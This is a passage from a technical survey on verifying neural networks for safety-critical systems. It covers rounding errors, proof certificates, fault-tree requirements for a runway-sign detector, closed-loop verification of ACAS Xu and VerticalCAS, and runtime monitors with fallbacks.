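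False proofs due to 32-bit rounding therefore seem to be confined to near-ties when the network's developers trained it in good faith. Engineers cannot assume this if they receive the weights from a supplier they do not trust. The conclusion also does not extend to quantisation or pruning, which can change the outputs much more than rounding does.

### The competition's new rule

The organisers of the verification competition tightened their rules in 2026 because of rounding. They had accepted counterexamples that missed the specified limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance changed the problem, because one tool could correctly prove the original property while another earned points for a counterexample that satisfied only the relaxed version.

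The organisers now rerun every counterexample in one fixed software environment, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor. The input must lie exactly within the specified limits. If a counterexample must produce an output of at least 1.5, an output of 1.5001 refutes the property, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. An output of 1.49995 falls short by less than $10^{-4}$, so it goes into a separate class. The tool that found it gets full points, but a tool that reported a proof loses no points for it.

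Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds. Using one fixed version of it makes the verdicts reproducible, but other software might still give a different result for a near-tie. If the organisers of a competition with published networks and standard file formats cannot resolve such cases, an aircraft maker should not expect a proof about an ONNX file to resolve them for its own processor.

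### Carrying a result over

The strongest link between the trained and deployed networks is bit-exact replication, where both give identical outputs for every input, so all test results carry over. To achieve this, engineers have to fix the precision, rounding and order of every operation. *TAO* (2025) notes that systems that remove variation in these run slower and take more engineering effort. Integer arithmetic makes replication easier because adding integers in any order gives the same sum, as long as no total exceeds the available range.

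A proof over real numbers does not necessarily hold for deployed software that replicates the trained model, because the training framework also rounds. The verifier must account for the arithmetic that the deployed software uses. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it follows that network's fixed order of operations and allows for its precision and rounding.

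If the outputs are not identical, engineers can try to prove a bound on the difference. Let $f$ be the verified network and $g$ the deployed one. Engineers can join the two into a single network that outputs $g(x) - f(x)$, and use a verifier to bound that output over the whole input set. VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new language for writing properties, can describe several networks at once. Joining the networks suits pruning and quantisation, but the joint network is larger and so often harder to verify. Rounding needs a separate analysis, such as Murray's, which adds up the largest possible error layer by layer.

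A proof about $f$ then carries over if it has enough slack. Suppose the requirement is that the output stays below $c$, and engineers have proved it with slack $m$:

$$f(x) \le c - m \quad\text{and}\quad |g(x) - f(x)| < m \quad\text{together give}\quad g(x) < c.$$

The small network from the worked proof outputs the distance between its two inputs, which is at most 1. If the limit is 1.5, the slack is 0.5. If the target rounds each input to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, each input changes by at most 1/30, so the output changes by at most 1/15, or about 0.067. This is well below the slack of 0.5, so the property still holds.

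With a limit of 1.05, the slack would be only 0.05 and the argument would fail, but the property would still be true because the stored inputs also lie between 0 and 1. So a failed margin argument does not show that the deployed network is unsafe. For a classifier, the slack must cover the errors in two scores, as with a Lipschitz bound. If each score can move by up to 0.1, the correct class must lead by more than 0.2.

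Murray's results show what such a margin costs. His method subtracts the largest possible rounding error from the network's lead before it certifies an image:

| Network | Certified in exact arithmetic | Certified with a margin for 32-bit rounding | The same, with a tighter bound from 64-bit runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

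Much of the loss on CIFAR-10 comes from a pessimistic bound rather than real rounding errors, since using measurements from 64-bit runs recovered about half of the loss. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

A margin chosen without bounding the error may be too small, even if it looks generous. Jia and Rinard warn against proving robustness for changes up to 0.1 and then claiming it only up to 0.09999. Nobody has shown that this gap covers the error, which may be much larger in some networks.

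A claim about a failure rate is easier to carry over from the trained network to the deployed one than a proof is. The inequality that links simulated and real tests also applies here, so the deployed network's failure probability exceeds the trained network's by at most the share of operational inputs on which their answers differ. Engineers can estimate that share from any representative recording, and the recording doesn't need labels, but the result does not support a claim about every input.

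### Repeating tests on the target

Engineers can avoid most of these arguments by testing the deployed network directly. A statistical guarantee from a test set applies to the network that produced the answers, however developers trained or converted it. Cima and colleagues therefore suggest running the final evaluation after any pruning or quantisation that needs further training. Engineers then convert the network, examine the differences, and verify on the target any results they could not carry over with enough confidence.

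The target may be too slow for very large tests. At six images per second, 15,000 images take about 42 minutes, but the 37 million that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of $2\times10^{-4}$ would take 71 days. Engineers can reuse the images and their labels, so they mainly need to repeat the tests whose results the conversion could change:

- They need to measure accuracy again unless they have proved that the conversion cannot affect it. Images on which the two best scores nearly tie deserve particular attention.
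- They should rerun known adversarial examples and search for new ones, because Jia and Rinard found that each implementation has its own. Quantisation makes most gradients zero, so testers can search on the original network and try the results on the target.
- Execution time, memory use and numerical overflow depend on the target, so tests in the training framework say little about them.

Proving properties of the deployed code itself would be better still, but the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the pieces and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong.

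### Checking the verifier

A verifier is software too, and a bug in it can produce a false proof. If a tool replaces or automates an activity required by DO-178C and nobody checks its output, developers must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is fit for its purpose. A faulty model compiler could introduce an error into the flight software, while a faulty verifier could fail to detect one.

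The training framework could count as a tool that can introduce errors, but Cima and colleagues doubt that anyone could qualify it to the standard required of such tools. In 2021, TensorFlow alone had more than 12,000 source files. Thorough tests on the target hardware may reduce the need for qualification, because they check what the framework produced. No comparable test can check a proof that covers infinitely many inputs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes direct verification of a mature neural network verifier as close to infeasible.

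A proof certificate, a written proof that a much simpler program can check, makes this unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes tree-shaped certificates, in which each branch is a case the verifier analyzed and each end point contains a short proof for that case.

For the small network and the limit of 1.5, the tree has two end points. In the case $x_1 \ge x_2$, the output is $y = x_1 - x_2$. Adding the constraints $x_1 \le 1$ and $-x_2 \le 0$ gives $y \le 1$. A counterexample would need $y > 1.5$, so this case contains none. The other case works the same way with the inputs swapped. The certificate records which constraints to add and the multiplier for each. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that the two cases cover every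 input.

Marabou can produce such certificates. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), its checker was originally part of Marabou. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a separate checker whose core has a machine-checked proof of soundness. Size is the main obstacle, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

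A valid certificate rules out a mistake by the verifier, but it applies to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. The analysis by the certifier that Murray refuted was correct for exact arithmetic, but no computer was running the network that way. Engineers therefore need both a checked proof and a margin for the difference between exact arithmetic and the target computer's arithmetic.

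## How does a result about the component count towards a requirement on the system?

A requirement on the system limits how often something hazardous happens, such as an aircraft taxiing up to a No Entry sign without an alert. Most results about a network concern one image or one advisory at a time. To work out from these results how often the hazard would happen, engineers need to know how errors combine across images, across components and over time.

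### From a safety objective to a miss rate per image

Pai derives the component's requirement from the system's. The safety assessment for the braking system rates a malfunction of its alert as minor, because pilots are expected to see the signs themselves. The objective is therefore at most $10^{-3}$ malfunctions per flight hour. Pai divides this allowance among the parts using a fault tree, which traces a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it. The ML component is allowed a $4\times10^{-4}$ probability of missing signs per flight. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so Pai halves this to $2\times10^{-4}$ per taxi operation, during which the aircraft passes about one sign.

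Quantitative fault trees normally contain only hardware failures, but Pai also includes the network's mistakes.

The component takes 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, then

$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

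This equals $2\times10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers the probability of missing a sign to $5\times10^{-5}$, a quarter of the objective's limit.

The share of images the network is allowed to miss depends heavily on the number of detections required. It is about 17% with five detections instead of six, and only about 8% with seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes the component more likely to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves false detections to future work and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. An earlier assessment of the same system used a different formula and allowed the network to miss 19% of images with five detections. By the binomial formula, the component would then miss about $4\times10^{-4}$ of signs, twice the objective.

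Pai then calculates how much test data the network needs. The gap between 0.124 and 0.1 is 0.024, and half of it, 0.012, serves as the permitted error in the measured miss rate. For a 0.1% chance of exceeding that error, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2\times0.012^2},$$

or 26,393 independent images. A network that misses 10% of them then very probably has a true miss rate of at most 11.2%. As Pai notes, this number is pessimistic. The normal approximation to the binomial distribution gives about 6,800.

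### When the network misses several images in a row

The 12 images come from little more than a second of taxiing, so the network's results on them are no more independent than its results on consecutive frames of a test video. To see how much this matters, suppose that some signs are harder than others, so each has its own miss rate, and that these rates average 0.1. The table shows how often the component would miss a sign if the rates followed a beta distribution, a standard choice for rates that vary.

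| Correlation between misses of the same sign | Share of signs missed | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.005% | a quarter |
| 0.01 | 0.018% | just within it |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 40 times |
| 0.5 | 7% | 360 times |
| 1 (all 12 images fail together) | 10% | 500 times |

In every row, the network misses 10% of images. A correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly all of Pai's margin, and consecutive video frames are probably correlated far more strongly.

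Pai recognises that the images are not independent and concludes that engineers can use the binomial model to set requirements but not to verify them. For verification, they must test the component on realistic, correlated sequences. This is right, but Pai also argues that the requirements are safe because random behaviour lies between always being right and consistently failing. On this view, any network that meets the requirements will also meet the safety objective.

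That does not follow from the requirement on single images. Behaviour between random and worst can also have a miss rate of 0.1, as the lower rows of the table show. Suppose a much better network misses one sign in every thousand in all 12 of its images, and detects every other sign in every image. Its miss rate per image is 0.001, a hundred times lower than the requirement allows, but the component misses five times as many signs as the objective allows. Pai's claim holds only because the list of requirements also includes the original objective for the whole component, and engineers would have to verify that objective directly.

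A requirement on single images would have to be much stricter to work for any correlation between misses. A sign is missed only if at least 7 of its 12 images are missed, so if the miss rate per image is $p$, the share of missed signs can be at most $12p/7$. When $p$ is 0.1, this limit is 17%, compared with 10% if all of a sign's images fail together. Guaranteeing a share below $2\times10^{-4}$ requires a miss rate of about 0.00012 per image, more than 800 times lower than Pai's figure.

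Testing whole encounters and counting signs is more practical. By the zero-failure rule, 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign would support the objective with 95% confidence. But a component that misses $5\times10^{-5}$ of signs, the rate the binomial model predicts, would have only about a 47% chance of passing. Developers who want to be reasonably sure of passing need a better component or a larger test that allows some failures.

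Pai also limits the share of misses within a set of 12 images to 0.187, one standard deviation above the average. This could help reveal clustered misses. But if engineers applied the limit to every set, it would allow only two misses per set, and a network with independent misses at the permitted rate would exceed it for 11% of signs.

### Contracts between components

A contract states what a component guarantees as long as certain assumptions about its inputs and surroundings hold. Contracts compose when one component's guarantee provides what the next one assumes. The braking system might have the following contracts, with made-up probabilities for the parts after the detector:

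| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Highest probability of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign detection | The camera is clean and calibrated | It confirms the sign at least 70 metres away | $2\times10^{-4}$ |
| Controller and warning system | The confirmation arrives at least 70 metres away | The alert sounds at least 66 metres away | $10^{-5}$ |
| Pilot and brakes | The alert sounds at least 66 metres away | The aircraft stops before the sign | $10^{-3}$ |

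If every assumption about the surroundings holds, the probability that the aircraft fails to stop is at most the sum, $1.21\times10^{-3}$. This is the union bound. Unlike the binomial model, it does not require failures to be independent, because any overlap between failures only lowers the true probability.

A false assumption raises the bound on the probability of failure much more. A contract has the form "if the assumption holds, then so does the guarantee", so it provides no guarantee when the assumption is false. Suppose the camera lens is wet in one taxi operation in a hundred. The component may still work well with a wet lens, but nobody has shown this, so engineers have to add the full 1% to the bound, which rises from 0.12% to 1.12%.

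Pai's derivation depends on several such assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. The camera must work properly, its images must arrive uncorrupted and in order, and the preparation step must not introduce anything harmful. The scene must also contain nothing that could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, such as a red-and-white advertisement beside the taxiway.

### Adding up proofs and simulated tests

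Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe a tool that combines contracts automatically. Engineers can support each contract with a machine-checked proof, with simulated tests, or with a stated assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. Each piece of evidence gives a minimum probability $p$ that the contract holds, and a confidence $c$ in that minimum. When a system needs both of two contracts, the tool calculates

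$$p = p_1 + p_2 - 1, \qquad c = c_1c_2.$$

The formula for $p$ is the union bound again. Multiplying the confidences assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but the assumption matters little when both confidences are high. For two results with 99.9% confidence each, multiplying gives 99.8001%, and the guaranteed minimum without independence is 99.8%.

In one case study, a car must keep its distance from the car in front. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera network, and uses the median of the three values. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow, but the camera network has no guarantee.

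If two of the three values are accurate, the median is too, because it lies between them or equals one of them. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the radar gives 20.4, the laser 19.7 and the camera 60, the median is 20.4. The proof therefore covers every scene in which both manufacturers' conditions hold, however badly the network performs. These scenes make up 35% of the simulated distribution, so all the tests can use scenes from the other 65%.

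The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind, using satellite positioning and a camera-based estimate of its own movement. The proof covers 53% of its scenes.

| Case study | Guaranteed success after 8 hours, whole system tested | After 8 hours, proofs and tests combined | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

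Only 47% of the drone's scenes need simulation, so eight hours cover about twice as many scenes, and the upper limit on the failure rate falls by half, from 0.39% to 0.19%. For the car, the combined method gave a better result after 15 minutes than whole-system testing did after eight hours, and skipping 35% of the scenes cannot save that much time. One possible reason is that the whole-system tests recorded failures in scenes that the combined argument treats as safe because of the manufacturers' guarantees.

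The benefit depends entirely on those guarantees. If the drone's sensor specifications were wrong in 1% of the scenes they cover, engineers would have to subtract 0.53 percentage points from the guaranteed success, lowering it to 99.28%, below the result from testing the whole system. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work, so both results apply only to simulated systems.

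Contracts save work when a component changes, because engineers only have to verify that component again if it still meets the same contract. Writing the proofs is also becoming faster. Vin and colleagues took a long time to write the car's proofs by hand, whereas Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. The verification tool generates the statements to be proved from the contracts and checks each proof, so a mistake by the AI could not produce a false guarantee.

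### Errors that feed back

An alert system can treat each sign separately, but a network that steers influences its own next input. Suppose that at every step a controller removes a tenth of a car's offset from the centre of its lane, while perception errors add up to 5 centimetres:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + e_t, \qquad |e_t| \le 0.05.$$

If the errors always push the car to the left, the offset grows to 0.5 metres, ten times the largest single error. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out and typically leave an offset of about 0.11 metres. With a weaker controller that removes only a hundredth of the offset at each step, a constant error could push the car 5 metres to the side. A bound on the network's error at one step is therefore not enough to show that the car stays in its lane.

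Closed-loop verification analyses the network together with the vehicle's motion. The simplest proof for the car uses an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true at every later step. If the offset is at most 0.5 metres now, it is at most $0.9\times0.5+0.05=0.5$ metres at the next step, so it never exceeds 0.5 metres.

For real networks, finding an invariant is difficult, so many tools start from a set of possible states and calculate which states can follow. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), which studies an aircraft taxiing system, explains that this method covers only a limited time. Tools can cover unlimited time by dividing the states into cells and calculating which cells can follow each one.

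The calculated set of states can easily grow too large. In the example, the controller's correction is always a tenth of the offset, in the opposite direction. Interval arithmetic loses this connection, so it allows an offset of 0.5 metres together with a correction of 0.05 metres in the same direction. Its range therefore grows at every step, even though the real car stays within 0.5 metres. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) preserves such connections by putting the network and the vehicle's motion into one calculation, then splitting both into smaller cases. This method improves considerably on earlier tools, but the paper still describes scalability as the central obstacle for networks and motions as complex as those in real applications.

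### Collisions despite proved properties

ACAS Xu shows that a proof about single advisories can fall far short of a proof of safety. Reluplex proved that the networks never answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead under certain conditions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the same networks prevent collisions. They made the problem easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

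The method rounds the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the networks. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on the ones that matter. The search starts from states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude and works backwards one second at a time. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found an encounter that the system fails to resolve.

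It usually found one in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, the original networks also failed to keep the aircraft apart. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get away in time. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the advisory changed suddenly as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the range of one of the network's inputs.

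Random simulation would have missed many of these encounters. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 collisions on average. When their altitudes converged, the average was 0.07. In 150 million encounters at the same altitude, no collision occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

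Bak and Tran proved that the system is safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the version that rounds its inputs. An aircraft maker could include the rounding in the product, which would probably make the advice slightly worse but much easier to verify.

Narrower conditions can lead to better results. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports closed-loop proofs for two simpler open-source systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The proofs assume limits on how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran describe an earlier proof for HorizontalCAS that fixed both aircraft's speeds and still took 227 hours of processor time.

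### Turning a system requirement into a network property

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with a control envelope, a rule specifying which actions are safe in each state. A single proof establishes that any controller that obeys the rule stays safe forever. A verifier then only has to show that the network always obeys it. This is a property of a single decision, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the aircraft through time.

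Suppose, for example, that a car is 30 metres behind another, is closing the gap at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its controller chooses a new action every second. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, then after one second the gap is 19 metres and the closing speed is 12 metres per second. Braking would then use up 14.4 metres of the gap, so the envelope allows the acceleration. If the initial gap were 22 metres, only 11 metres would remain after that second, so the envelope would forbid it. As long as the controller never makes a forbidden choice, it can always still brake in time.

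Teuber and colleagues applied this method to VerticalCAS, using an envelope from earlier research on ACAS X. They checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory, against intruders in level flight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, but the other six were unsafe. In one counterexample, the system told the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, leading to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, the two networks that had been safe also had counterexamples.

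The method finds every region of unsafe inputs, which could help engineers retrain the networks. Each of the six networks had between about 5,300 and 49,400 such regions. The proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and the networks had only 270 ReLU neurons. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also uses these open-source systems and warns that a wrong advisory can steer an aircraft towards the intruder.

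### Models of perception error

A camera network's inputs have no precise definition, so closed-loop proofs for vision-based control usually replace the camera and network with a model of their errors. One approach is a perception contract, which limits how far the estimated position may be from the true one. If a controller is safe whenever the estimate is within half a metre of the true position, engineers can test separately how often the network is that accurate.

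Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use probabilities instead of a fixed limit in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They divide the possible states into small tiles, place the system in each tile many times, and record the estimates. If 20 of 200 estimates in a tile are wrong by a certain amount, the true probability of that error is probably between 6% and 15%. The model keeps the whole range, and a program called a model checker calculates the lowest probability of success that these ranges allow.

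One test used a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier. From the starting point, the model guaranteed success in at least 69% of runs, while the vehicle succeeded in every test run under the same conditions. The guarantee was sound but very conservative. It also depended heavily on the size of the tiles. In a separate comparison, the guarantee was 3.6% with tiles one unit wide and 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide.

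Their other example is a car that must gain momentum to climb a hill and uses a network to estimate its position from noisy images. For starting states close to the goal, the model guaranteed success with a probability of 99.91%. From one of these states, the car could reach the goal in about four steps at its current speed. The model already had about 23,000 transitions, and Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation.

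Such a guarantee holds only while the error model fits the surroundings. Peper and colleagues therefore collect new data in each new environment and calculate how likely it is that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. For the simulated vehicle, this confidence was 65% to 78% in unchanged conditions. It fell to zero when they added a constant error of 2.45 units or more to the estimates, an error large enough to cut the success rate to 50.5% or less. They excluded smaller shifts because they could not clearly classify them, so the experiment does not show whether the check would detect a gradual decline. They also report the median confidence over all tiles, although their theorem supports only the lowest, which was too unstable to be useful.

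The model has the same weakness as the binomial formula for signs. It draws a new error at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, but fog or a dirty lens lasts for many steps and can push every estimate in the same direction. In the lane example, a constant error moved the car more than four times as far as random errors typically did. Engineers could add weather to the state, but that would increase the number of tiles further.

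### Tests that only the complete system can pass

Some failures arise only when the parts work together, so engineers have to test the integrated system even if every component meets its contract. Timing can cause such failures. Suppose the runway-sign network misses 10% of images independently, as in Pai's calculation, but an overloaded computer drops 3 of the 12 images. The component then needs 6 detections from 9 images, and the probability of missing the sign rises from 0.005% to 0.8%, although the network's accuracy and the confirmation rule haven't changed. Engineers can find this problem only by running the camera, computer and alert together at full load.

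Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose fog covers 1% of taxi operations, and the detector misses 2% of signs in fog and none otherwise. Its average miss rate is $2\times10^{-4}$, which meets the objective. If pilots miss about 1% of signs overall, multiplying the two rates suggests that both miss the same sign in two out of a million operations. But if pilots miss half of the signs in fog, this happens in one operation in 10,000, 50 times as often. Tests in fog with real pilots, in a simulator or on a closed taxiway, can reveal this, while separate tests of pilots and detectors cannot.

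Tests with people also have to check the three-second reaction time in the braking example, including after repeated false alerts have made pilots slower to respond. For collision avoidance, flight tests have to include sensor noise, pilots who follow advisories late or only partly, and intruders that change course, all of which Bak and Tran left out. The results show whether the assumptions behind a closed-loop proof hold. If pilots take five seconds to follow an advisory and the proof includes no delay, engineers have to repeat the proof with the delay included.

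## How can the methods be combined to meet a requirement?

A limit on a component's failure rate covers all the inputs the component receives in operation, but one method doesn't have to cover them all. Engineers can split the component's requirement among groups of inputs, much as contracts split a system's requirement among its components. They use proof where they can define an acceptable answer mathematically, tests where they can only judge answers one at a time, and a fallback where they do not trust the network.

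Two methods can also share the same inputs. Ghalan and colleagues used clear and foggy images from 133 camera positions on their arterial road. Trying every combination of ten fog strengths across those positions would take $10^{133}$ simulated drives. A proof covered all the strengths in minutes, but it treated each image separately, so only test drives could show how the car reacted to its own steering errors.

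### A worked sum

Consider a component with a few numerical inputs, such as a collision-avoidance network, and suppose that it may fail on at most $2\times10^{-4}$ of demands. A demand is an occasion on which the system needs an answer. A runtime monitor checks each input during operation and passes suspicious ones to a fallback, such as a simpler conventional program. With made-up figures, the evidence might look like this:

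| Inputs | Share of demands | Evidence | Highest failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions where every answer is acceptable | 70% | Proof | 0 | 0 |
| The rest of the ODD | 29% | Random tests | $5\times10^{-4}$ | $1.45\times10^{-4}$ |
| Inputs that the monitor rejects | 1% | Tests of the fallback | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Inputs outside the ODD that the monitor misses | 0.001% | None, so all count as failures | 1 | $10^{-5}$ |
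| Total | | | | $1.65\times10^{-4}$ |

The total is within the limit. By the zero-failure rule, the tested region needs about 6,000 tests for 95% confidence, compared with about 15,000 if engineers tested the whole domain against the original limit.

In general, if a proof covers a share $s$ of demands and the limit is $p$, the remaining demands need about $3(1-s)/p$ failure-free tests, which would be 4,500 here. The example needs more tests because part of the allowance goes to the fallback and the missed inputs, and some is left unused.

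All 6,000 tests must come from the tested region. Only 29% of demands fall there, so engineers would have to record about 20,700 random demands to find that many. The proof therefore saves work in running and marking tests, but not in collecting inputs.

Now suppose air traffic changes, and the shares become 49%, 50% and 1%. The tested region then contributes $2.5\times10^{-4}$, the total rises to $2.7\times10^{-4}$, and the component misses its objective. The network is the same, and every proof and test result is still correct. Because the proof covers only part of the ODD, the total again depends on the operational profile.

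The split makes this dependence easy to manage, because an operator can count the demands that fall in the tested region during service without knowing whether the answers were correct. If the other figures stay the same, the component meets its limit as long as that region receives at most 36% of all demands.

A verifier can also calculate the shares itself if engineers supply the profile. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the inputs into regions that are provably safe, provably unsafe or undecided, and keep refining the undecided ones. If the safe regions hold 97% of the probability and the unsafe ones 1%, the failure probability lies between 1% and 3%. This range is guaranteed only for the profile the engineers supplied.

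### How the confidence levels combine

If the table's limits for the tested region, the fallback and the missed inputs each have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%, so the total has a guaranteed confidence of only 85%. To reach 95% overall, engineers can require about 98.3% confidence in each limit, which raises the number of tests from 6,000 to about 8,200. These figures hold whether or not the three results are independent.

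The shares are also estimates, but errors in them matter less. If 29% of 10,000 independent recorded demands fall in the tested region, the 95% upper limit on the region's true share is about 29.8%. Using that limit instead of 29% adds only $4\times10^{-6}$ to the total.

The smallest contribution can require the most testing to support. To show by sampling that the monitor misses at most one out-of-domain input in 100,000 demands, engineers need about 300,000 independent demands without such a miss. That is 20 times as many as required for the whole-domain test that the split was meant to avoid.

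Engineers therefore save effort only if evidence for this part takes less work to obtain. It may when the inputs are numbers, since a few lines of conventional code can check that a distance lies between 0 and 60,760 feet. Engineers have no comparable check for whether a camera image belongs to the ODD.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as an unusual input, an uncertain network or poor visibility, because it doesn't know the correct answer. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, also points out this limitation.

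*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for the object detector of a self-parking car. During design, engineers trace each hazard back to measurable conditions, such as fog, rain, light and speed. They combine these conditions with evidence about the data and the detector in a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. In operation, the car measures the conditions and calculates how likely the detector is to work correctly. The monitor can warn only of conditions that the engineers listed.

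Designers must also weigh missed inputs against false alarms. In the worked sum, suppose that one demand in 1,000 lies outside the ODD and the monitor recognises 99% of these. It then misses one demand in 100,000, as the table assumes. But it sends 1% of all demands to the fallback and is right to reject only about 0.1%, so about nine in ten rejections are false alarms. A stricter monitor would miss fewer inputs but raise more false alarms.

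The fallback's failure rate has to hold for the demands it receives, which are often the difficult ones. Suppose a sign detector's monitor hands over 1% of demands to the pilot, all in fog, and the pilot misses half of those signs. These misses alone contribute 0.5% to the system's failure rate, which is 25 times the limit of 0.02%.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller runs the system until a monitor switches to a simpler, verified one. For a system that steers, the monitor must also switch early enough for the verified controller to keep the system safe. If that controller needs 20 metres to stop a car, switching 15 metres before an obstacle is too late.

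### Adding up thousands of cells

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide inputs into many small cells instead of the few large groups used in the worked sum. They estimate the network's failure rate in each cell and weight it by how often operational inputs fall there, just as engineers weight test results for rare conditions.

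Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, a maker of trains and railway signalling. A network has to sort points in a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green signals. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the smallest distance between two recorded points of different classes, here 0.004013, and choose cells slightly narrower than that. Each of the 62,500 cells should then have a single correct answer.
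2. Estimate the operational profile by smoothing the positions of the recorded points.
3. Take each cell's correct class from the recorded points in it. If a cell is empty, let the network vote by classifying random points there, and treat the majority answer as correct. Count a cell with points of both classes as a complete failure.
4. Run the network on random points in every cell, and add up the error rates with the profile as weights.

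| Dataset | Error on an ordinary test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, the unweighted average over all cells is only 0.30%, clearly lower than the weighted average, because the mistakes cluster around the boundary between the classes, where many of the recorded points lie.

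But the estimates are probably too low. If the test points follow the profile, the ordinary test error estimates the same quantity directly, and for the sparse dataset it is almost ten times as high. Dong and colleagues take the low cell error in the Siemens example as a sign that the network is robust. The low error could also come from their third step, where a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell gets a perfect score. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the gap between the two estimates is widest for the sparse dataset and narrowest for the dense one.

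The reported margins of error are too small to cover this gap. For the Siemens example, the 97.5% upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper's formula and printed variance instead give a limit of about 0.88%, still less than half the test error.

The input space for images has too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and test only a sample of cells. They applied this to an underwater robot that recognises objects such as pipes and barrels, and to a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the sign detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a loss, which a robustness score alone doesn't show, can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the component less reliable overall.

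A formal proof can replace the sampling within a cell, but only when the component has few input variables. Suppose a verifier proves that the component is correct throughout a box 90% as wide as the cell in every direction. With two input variables, the box fills 81% of the cell, so at most 19% of the cell can fail. With the 3,072 input variables of a small colour image, the box fills about $10^{-140}$ of the cell, so the proof barely limits the cell's failure rate.

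### Using proofs to tighten statistical bounds

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, combine proofs with a Hoeffding bound. In their example, a network makes errors on 5 of 100 independent test inputs. At 95% confidence, the bound adds a margin of 12.2 percentage points, so the true error rate could be as high as 17.2%. If a verifier has also proved the network correct in a region that receives 21% of operational inputs, they calculate that the chance that the 17.2% limit is wrong falls from 5% to 2.5%.

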